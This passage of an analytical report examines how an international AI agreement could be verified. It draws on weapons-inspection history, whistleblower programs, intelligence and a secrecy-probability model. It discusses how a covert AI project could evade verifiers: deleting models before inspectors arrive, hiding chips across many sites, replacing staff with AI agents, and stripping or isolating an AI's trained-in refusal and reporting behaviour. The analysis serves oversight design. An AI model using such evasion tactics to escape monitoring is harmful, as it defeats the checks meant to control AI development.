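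Ignoring gaps would have been wrong in Syria, where the missing weapons were real. But inspectors there had samples that contradicted the government's account, and they couldn't visit sites freely. In Iraq, inspectors returned in November 2002 with wide access. By March 7, 2003, the IAEA had made 247 inspections at 147 sites and found no sign of a revived nuclear program, though it asked for more time. The suspicions about Iraq came largely from the previous four years, when no inspectors were there. Baute writes that people took every speculation at face value in that period, and that satellite images were far from enough to settle whether Iraq had a nuclear program.

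### How the IAEA changed its inspections

The discoveries in Iraq led the IAEA to look for undeclared activity as well as check declarations. Its main new tool was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state can add to its basic inspection agreement. A state that adds it must declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, exports of nuclear equipment, enrichment research that uses no nuclear material, and every building at a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. Under these rules, they could have asked to see the other three-quarters of Tuwaitha.

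The protocol is optional. In June 2025, the IAEA had inspection agreements in force with 191 states, but only about three-quarters of them also had the protocol. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times during a dispute.

Environmental sampling became routine in the 1990s. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory searches the dust for uranium or plutonium. The laboratory can measure how enriched the uranium is from a single particle a thousandth of a millimeter across. Enrichment plants handle uranium as a gas, and small leaks leave particles that are very hard to clean up completely, as Iran found at Kalaye Electric.

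The IAEA also changed when states must report their plans. Since 1992 it has asked for a new plant's design as soon as the government decides to build it, which closes the gap that Iran used at Natanz. Inspectors compare the drawings with the building during construction, when they can still see the pipes and the spaces behind the walls, and they check again later for alterations. Iran accepted the rule in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it would no longer follow it. Iran used that announcement to justify not having reported Fordow, though the IAEA replied that a state can't drop the rule on its own.

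Early design checks would suit data centers well. A second cable that bypasses a network tap is much easier to notice before the floors and ceilings are closed. Inspectors could also record the power and cooling capacity of every new building before any chips arrive.

### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than the nuclear treaty. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state can't refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Once the inspectors reach the country, the state may take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, though they can monitor the exits in the meantime.

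Members have had this right to demand an inspection since 1997 and have never used it, even against Syria. One reason is that the accusing government has to go public and probably reveal some of its intelligence. If the inspectors find nothing, because the accusation was wrong or the evidence is gone, the suspect looks innocent and the accuser looks foolish. The accused may also demand an inspection in return. Quiet consultations are safer, and in Syria's case the OPCW had its own team asking questions for years.

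Supporters can argue that the threat of inspection alone deters cheating, but nobody can check this because no inspections have taken place. The first request will also seem more hostile the longer the right to make one goes unused.

The draft AI treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues makes such inspections even harder to call, because its Executive Council has to agree by consensus. The chemical weapons rule would suit an AI agreement better, since an accused superpower couldn't block an inspection with its vote alone.

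Making inspections routine would also help, because a visit would then imply no accusation. The New START treaty of 2010 let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year without giving a reason. They carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. An AI agreement could give each side a similar quota and let it choose which buildings to inspect, including undeclared ones.

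### Nuclear and computing traces

An inspector who reaches the right building late may still find enriched uranium, because its radioactivity fades over hundreds of millions of years and particles of it lodge in cracks and ventilation ducts. A computation leaves no comparable trace. A chip's working memory normally loses its contents soon after the power is cut, and an operator can erase the disks. The chip looks much the same whether it has trained a forbidden model or served customers, and it contains nothing like the americium clock to date the work.

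Delay is therefore a bigger problem for AI inspectors than for arms inspectors. Iraq had time to remove heavy magnets while inspectors waited at the gate for three days, but the convoy was visible from a water tower. The 24 hours that the draft treaty allows would be enough to delete a model at a secret data center, and nobody outside would see it happen. Inspectors would do better to look for equipment that can't be removed in a day, such as thousands of chips, their cooling equipment and the cables that supply them. If the agreement bans undeclared clusters, finding this hardware proves a breach even if every disk is empty.

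Iraq's oversized power supply at Tarmiya is probably the nearest nuclear equivalent to a hidden data center. But Iran's switch to centrifuges, a more efficient method, made the plants smaller and less conspicuous. More efficient AI chips and training methods would do the same for data centers.

Monitoring supply chains could also help catch covert AI research, where it has some advantages over nuclear monitoring. Iraq bought uranium from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and extracted more from its own phosphate rock, whereas very few companies can make advanced chips. But nuclear inspectors had more time. Most of these deceptions lasted a decade or more before anyone exposed them, and neither Iraq nor Iran had built a nuclear weapon by then. The covert training runs that Rahman modelled would take about two years.

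### Which nuclear methods could work for AI

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA methods and discusses three in detail. Krawec considers a database of public information the most feasible. Twice a day, the IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts and labels them by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard each entry. An AI version could cover research papers, patents and hardware shipments, and researchers could build it without any government's consent.

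Baute gives some support for this. Public information from the late 1980s, combined with fuller declarations and other states' intelligence, would have revealed more about Iraq's intentions before the war. But a covert AI project wouldn't publish its results, so the database would be more useful for spotting purchases, construction and researchers who stop publishing.

Krawec rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible, since AI companies already publish reports on their new models. The IAEA encourages states to volunteer more trade data than they are required to report, which helps it check other states' declarations. A cheating party can leave out whatever would expose it, so its voluntary reports do little to show that it has declared everything unless someone else's records cover the same goods.

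The third method is a full inventory of the hardware in each data center, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that states submit. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no international body could currently require it. These ratings measure how easy a method would be to introduce now, not how well it would detect cheating. An agreement with its own inspectorate would make the inventory feasible. The inventory would then probably be the most valuable of the three methods, because the comparison with factory records described earlier depends on it.

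More broadly, Krawec recommends comparing information from several independent sources, as the IAEA does with states' reports, its own inspections and outside information. The five cases support this. North Korea's samples and the satellite images each pointed to undeclared work, and identifying the plant at Tarmiya took an inspector's photographs, intelligence and the help of retired bomb engineers.

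### The cases nobody knows about

All five cases are known because they failed, so they can't show how often concealment works. Five exposed cases imply about five hidden ones if half of all such projects come to light, and about 45 if only a tenth do. The durations in the table may also understate how long concealment can last, because a project that has stayed secret for 30 years wouldn't be included.

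Luck and politics also played a large part in exposing these programs. Iraq's came to light after the country invaded Kuwait and lost the war, and inspectors learned most of what they now know about Syria's after a revolution. Ordinary inspections produced the first proof only in North Korea. An AI agreement can't rely on a war or revolution to expose a violation within two years.

The evidence from post-war Iraq is less affected by this bias, because the Iraq Survey Group searched the country whether or not anything was hidden there. It found that the inspections of the 1990s had missed very little. But Iraq had to accept those inspectors' authority because it had been defeated, and no major power is likely to grant the same authority voluntarily.

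The bias also leaves out successes, since a government that decides not to cheat leaves no case to study. Iraq allows a rare comparison because the same government was in power both with and without inspectors present. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq hid some forbidden missile projects in 1992 and 1993, halted them once regular monitoring was in place, and resumed forbidden missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when the inspectors were gone. UNMOVIC had helped run the system it was judging, but senior Iraqis, including the former head of the weapons programs, also said in interviews that the inspections had deterred them.

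## Insiders, the public and intelligence services

Most of the checks described so far need the prover to provide something, such as a log, a list of chips or access to a building. An engineer who reports a covert project, or a foreign intelligence service that reads its messages, needs nothing from the prover. Scher ranks these two sources above any technical check for finding covert projects and notes that both are well established. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest whistleblower programs to find data centers that physical detection misses.

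These judgments are informal because nobody has tried either method against a secret AI project. Baker and colleagues include whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence among their six layers of verification, but say it is unclear how effective each of the three is.

Insiders can also reveal an attack on the log itself. A state that wanted to falsify its records would need people to find flaws in the hardware, tamper with chips or secretly put an altered design into production. A hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that many people at a manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip, because the change needs several approvals and physical tests.

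### Who reports, and when

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers a random sample of 30 people from published lists of well-known whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020. At least 90 percent worked for the organization they reported, mostly as executives or mid-level staff. At least 87 percent had a moral motive, and at least a third also had a grudge. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and at least four received death threats.

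At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. But half of the first reports went to someone inside the organization, and in a covert state project that could be the person running it. Where the wrongdoing was ongoing and had a known end, it typically lasted about three years, whereas the covert training runs that Rahman modelled would be over in two.

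The sample includes only people whose reports succeeded, and nearly three-quarters of the cases are American, so it can't show how often insiders stay silent or what someone in a Chinese military laboratory would do.

### Rewards and asylum

Scher proposes secure channels for whistleblowers, including anonymous ones, and rewards modelled on those of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Because many AI whistleblowers would give up lucrative careers, Beri and Baker would offer them a larger share unless the penalties were very high. The reward must stay below the penalty, or an employee and employer could break the rules together, pay the fine and split the profit.

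Rewarding insiders with money from fines works better against companies than against states. A government running a secret project is unlikely to pay a fine, so other parties would have to fund the reward. The draft treaty includes no payments because governments might see them as rewarding citizens for betraying their country.

The draft instead offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and help leaving the country. It also cancels any contract that forbids reporting and treats retaliation as a violation of the treaty. Including the family matters because a government can punish relatives who stay behind. A 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to weapons scientists from the former Soviet Union provides some precedent.

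Leaders can also order staff to report violations. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, told all employees to report any activity outside the agency's legal charter, and their answers filled nearly 700 pages. Scher suggests that heads of government declare covert AI research a serious offense, even for people acting on orders. This would help against officials who act on their own, but a leader who had approved a covert project could make the same declaration.

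### Whistleblower law in late 2026

Existing laws mainly protect people who report a company to their own government. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that American public employees generally have stronger protection than private ones, although private companies build most of the leading models. Federal law protects private employees who report certain offenses, such as securities fraud. In May 2025 senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to cover reports of AI dangers that may not break any existing law.

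*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that whistleblowers deserve more attention because intellectual property law, including trade secrecy, often keeps outsiders from seeing how an AI system works.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The act's special protection covers only employees responsible for handling critical safety risks and leaves out contractors, who might install undeclared chips. The California report warned that covering contractors would cost more because companies would need additional reporting channels.

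The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act. Since the act exempts military and national-security systems, someone who revealed a secret defense project might have no breach to report.

China lets people report AI services to the authorities for breaking its rules. But under its criminal law, giving state secrets to a foreign organization can be punished by life in prison, or by death in the most serious cases. American espionage law also allows life imprisonment or death for giving defense secrets to a foreign government. Both countries would therefore have to change their secrecy laws as part of an AI agreement before an insider could safely report a state project to the verifier.

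### Checking a report without exposing the person

Any open channel will receive many useless reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and rewarded 47 people. The other tips weren't all false, and rewards often come years after a tip, but staff had to read every one. Critics cited by Beri and Baker estimate that 30 to 50 people do this work, which is roughly 500 to 800 tips each.

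A false report can do great harm if secrecy prevents anyone from checking it. In 1999 an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball sought asylum in Germany and described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. German intelligence passed on his reports but didn't let American intelligence officers question him. His story became central to the American case for invading Iraq, and in 2011 he admitted making it up. Offering asylum can attract honest witnesses, but it also gives people a reason to lie.

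A government could also plant reports, for example to get inspectors into a rival's military bases. Enough false reports could use up the draft treaty's yearly limit on challenge inspections.

The verifier can reduce these risks by asking for facts it can check without trusting the witness, such as chip serial numbers, delivery dates or a hash of the code. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's secret nuclear plant, gave a British newspaper about 60 photographs that weapons experts could use to judge his account. The photographs made the report credible, but Israeli agents abducted Vanunu before it appeared, and he spent 18 years in prison.

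An inspection can also expose the source if only a few people knew about the site. If inspectors had a quota of routine visits, as under New START, they could include the reported building among them. For searches of files and computers, Scher suggests warrants from an international judge whom the host country has accepted. Someone is less likely to warn the site if fewer officials know about a warrant in advance.

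The draft treaty's protection for whistleblowers has a serious weakness. The treaty requires its technical body to protect their identities, but also to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A Chinese engineer's report could therefore reach the Chinese government. The engineer would be safer reporting directly to another party, which the draft also allows. A better draft would exempt whistleblower reports from the duty to share.

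### Societal verification

In the late 1950s, arms-control researchers realized that inspectors could never search a whole country for hidden bombs. *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), a study led by Seymour Melman at Columbia University, discussed "inspection by the people", in which ordinary citizens would report violations, and included an opinion poll on the idea from several countries. In 1961 Lewis Bohn proposed questioning officials who would have to know about a violation, as well as inspecting what had been built. The physicist Joseph Rotblat later promoted these ideas as "societal verification", and wanted every country to make reporting a violation a right and a duty.

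The internet has made it much easier to organize such reports. In 2009 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA placed ten red balloons around the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. A team from MIT won in under nine hours by paying people who found a balloon and those who had recruited them. It also had to sort through many false reports, some deliberate. A hidden data center is harder to recognize than a red balloon, and a state that hides one can arrest people who report it.

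Outside researchers can avoid that danger by using public data. In 2021 a team in California used commercial satellite images to find about 120 missile silos under construction in a Chinese desert. Epoch AI similarly uses permits and images to locate AI data centers. The verifier can read the published results, and anyone can check them against the same images without knowing who first noticed the site.

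Baker and colleagues treat public information only as a supplement, since a careful violator can avoid leaving public traces. News reports and social media posts may reveal construction. Unusual scientific, economic or military advances may point to a secret AI system, though perhaps only after it has done harm. A project that uses its AI solely for more AI research would leave fewer such signs. Scher expects public sources to work best against researchers who break the rules openly, for example by publishing their results out of conviction.

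### Intelligence services

Intelligence services can intercept messages, recruit agents and trace payments for chips or staff. According to Scher, watching a known laboratory is fairly straightforward because the service knows whose messages and accounts to examine, but to find an unknown project, it has to start with clues such as several chip engineers leaving their jobs at once or a small company renting far more computing power than its business needs.

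Arms-control treaties since the 1970s have forbidden parties to interfere with each other's satellites and other technical means of verification. The 1979 SALT II treaty also restricted the encryption of missile-test signals when it impeded verification. That rule would be hard to copy for AI, because every company encrypts its traffic for good reasons. These treaties also don't protect human spies, so a state can still imprison an agent who finds a covert project.

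The draft treaty relies on its parties' intelligence services and gives its technical body no spies of its own. A government may be reluctant to share what it learns, because quoting an intercepted message can reveal to the suspect which phone or computer is compromised. Services therefore usually share information on the condition that the recipient asks before passing it on.

Sharing intelligence can also damage inspectors' credibility. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq for its own spying. The reports supported Iraq's complaints and made it harder for later inspectors to appear independent.

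A government can protect its source by giving the inspectors only a location and letting them collect their own evidence. Other parties then don't have to trust the government's intelligence. But the government still decides when to share the location, and may wait to learn more, as Western governments did with Fordow. The arrangement also favors the United States and China, since few other countries have intelligence services able to check American or Chinese claims.

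### Interviews, polygraphs and stings

Inspectors can look for inconsistencies by questioning people separately about the same work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* points out that inspectors already question staff at nuclear plants and banks. Routine interviews also protect whistleblowers, because if inspectors interview all 300 of a developer's employees, nobody can easily tell which one revealed something.

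The draft treaty lets a researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent abuse, but few people will describe their government's crimes in front of its officials. Before the 2003 war, many Iraqi scientists would speak to inspectors only with a government witness or tape recorder present. The Security Council had authorized the inspectors to take scientists and their families abroad for interviews, but the inspectors had not done so by the time the war began. A neutral observer chosen by both sides might be a better safeguard against abuse.

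Scher suggests adding polygraphs, which record signs of stress such as pulse and sweating. The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) require them for all personnel, but the evidence for using them to screen large groups is poor. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical test of 10,000 employees, of whom ten were spies, and assumed generous accuracy. A threshold strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people, while one that failed only about 40 innocent people would let eight spies pass. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

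Scher would fund research into better lie detection and thinks that even weak signals could prompt further investigation. Baker and colleagues leave such research off their list of priorities because the technology would be too easy to abuse. Their caution seems justified, since a reliable lie detector would be at least as useful to secret police as to treaty inspectors.

In a sting, undercover investigators would offer researchers jobs on a fake covert project, or ask chip owners to rent chips to it. In a similar test in 2007, investigators for the US Congress set up a fake company, obtained a license for radioactive material within 28 days and altered it so that they could order much more. A sting could show whether cloud providers check their customers. It would deter private evaders, who couldn't be sure that a buyer or employer was genuine. Against a state, it would be ordinary espionage,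 and the state could warn its staff to ignore outside offers.

### The arithmetic of secrecy

The more people know a secret, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. If N people know about a project and each has a chance q of exposing it in any one year, independently of the others, the chance of exposure within t years is

1 − (1 − q)^(N×t)

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated q from three exposed American scandals: the NSA's internet surveillance program PRISM, the Tuskegee study that left Black men's syphilis untreated, and misleading forensic work at the FBI. For each case, Grimes used the largest number of people who could have known and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time the secret came out. PRISM and the FBI case each stayed secret for six years. PRISM, with up to 30,000 people, gives a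 q of about 4 in a million, and the FBI case, with up to 500, gives about 245 in a million.

Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The table applies Grimes's two rates to projects of those sizes and to a much smaller one.

| People who know | 2 years, low rate | 2 years, high rate | 10 years, low rate | 10 years, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
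| 20 | 0.02% | 1% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 287 | 0.2% | 13% | 1% | 51% |
| 1,254 | 1% | 46% | 5% | 95% |

A two-year project would need about 590 insiders at the high rate, or about 35,000 at the low rate, to reach the 25 percent chance of detection that deterred cheating in the earlier example.

Grimes's own formula gives somewhat lower figures for large projects because it allows for at most one expected leak a year. For 1,254 people at the high rate, it gives 41 percent over two years instead of 46, a trivial difference compared with the uncertainty in q.

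Robbins (2017) points out in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that the number of insiders is mostly guesswork. The PRISM figure counts the NSA's entire staff, though perhaps only hundreds knew. With 300 insiders, q would be about 100 times higher. But the true rate may be lower, because all three secrets came out, which gives the sample the same bias as the exposed weapons programs. Hagen (2022) makes this objection in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* and adds that the public often ignores leaks and that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. Both points apply to a covert project that has to hide for just two years.

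The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. With that many insiders for three years, even the low rate gives a 78 percent chance of exposure. The American public learned about the project only after the bombing of Hiroshima, partly because most of the workers didn't know what they were making. But several of those who did know told the Soviet Union. That kind of leak would help a verifier, because an insider has to reach only one rival government.

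### When AI agents replace the staff

At the high rate, a project of 300 people has a 14 percent chance of exposure over two years. If AI agents did nearly all the work and only 20 people knew about the project, the chance would be 1 percent.

If the staff shrinks during the project, the formula has to add up the risk from each period, as Grimes (2016) does in *Correction*. Grimes's original paper treated a shrinking group as if it had always been its current size, so the calculated chance that the secret had already come out could fall over time. If AI agents replaced 280 of the 300 people after one year, and those people stopped being a risk when they left, the two-year total would be 320 person-years instead of 600, and the chance of exposure would be about 8 percent.

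But people who lose their jobs still know the secret, and some will leave with a grudge. Automation therefore protects a project mainly if the project never hires people for that work. This is another reason to start an agreement before AI systems can do most of the research.

Baker and colleagues expect that projects could still need leaders and people to build and maintain data centers. Suppose Plan A's covert project used the 50 sites it would need to avoid satellite detection, and ten people at each site knew its purpose. It would then have 500 insiders and, at the high rate, a 22 percent chance of exposure over two years. Spreading the chips across more sites helps hide them from satellites but may create more witnesses. The project could respond by telling technicians that they were working for an ordinary cloud company.

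Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse forbidden work and report it, which would create "AI whistleblowers". A covert project could remove this behavior, but the people who removed it would be additional potential witnesses. The project could also run the AI on machines with no outside connection, so that it could not send a report. Refusal might then be more useful than reporting, because it would at least slow the work.

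### Closed societies and repression

q probably differs greatly between countries. A state that watches its scientists closely, controls their travel and can punish their families should have fewer leaks. If such a state's q were a tenth of the high rate, a two-year project would need about 5,900 insiders instead of 590 to reach the 25 percent level. Open societies would therefore be easier to check, and the United States might object that whistleblowers would expose its violations more often than China's. Foreign intelligence and asylum can narrow this gap, and people did defect from secret Soviet programs. But neither intelligence nor asylum can guarantee a witness in time.

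Scher considers whistleblower programs minimally invasive and hard to misuse. That seems right for a program that only receives reports about hidden chips and forbidden research, but it is less true of one that pays people to inform on colleagues and sends the reports to their own government. China already pays citizens for reports of foreign spying, and a similar program for AI violations could be used to denounce rivals or dissidents. An agreement could reduce this danger by requiring reports to go to a body outside the accused person's country and limiting what that body may investigate.

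Interviews and intelligence gathering carry more risk because a government could use the records they produce to find people who might report it.
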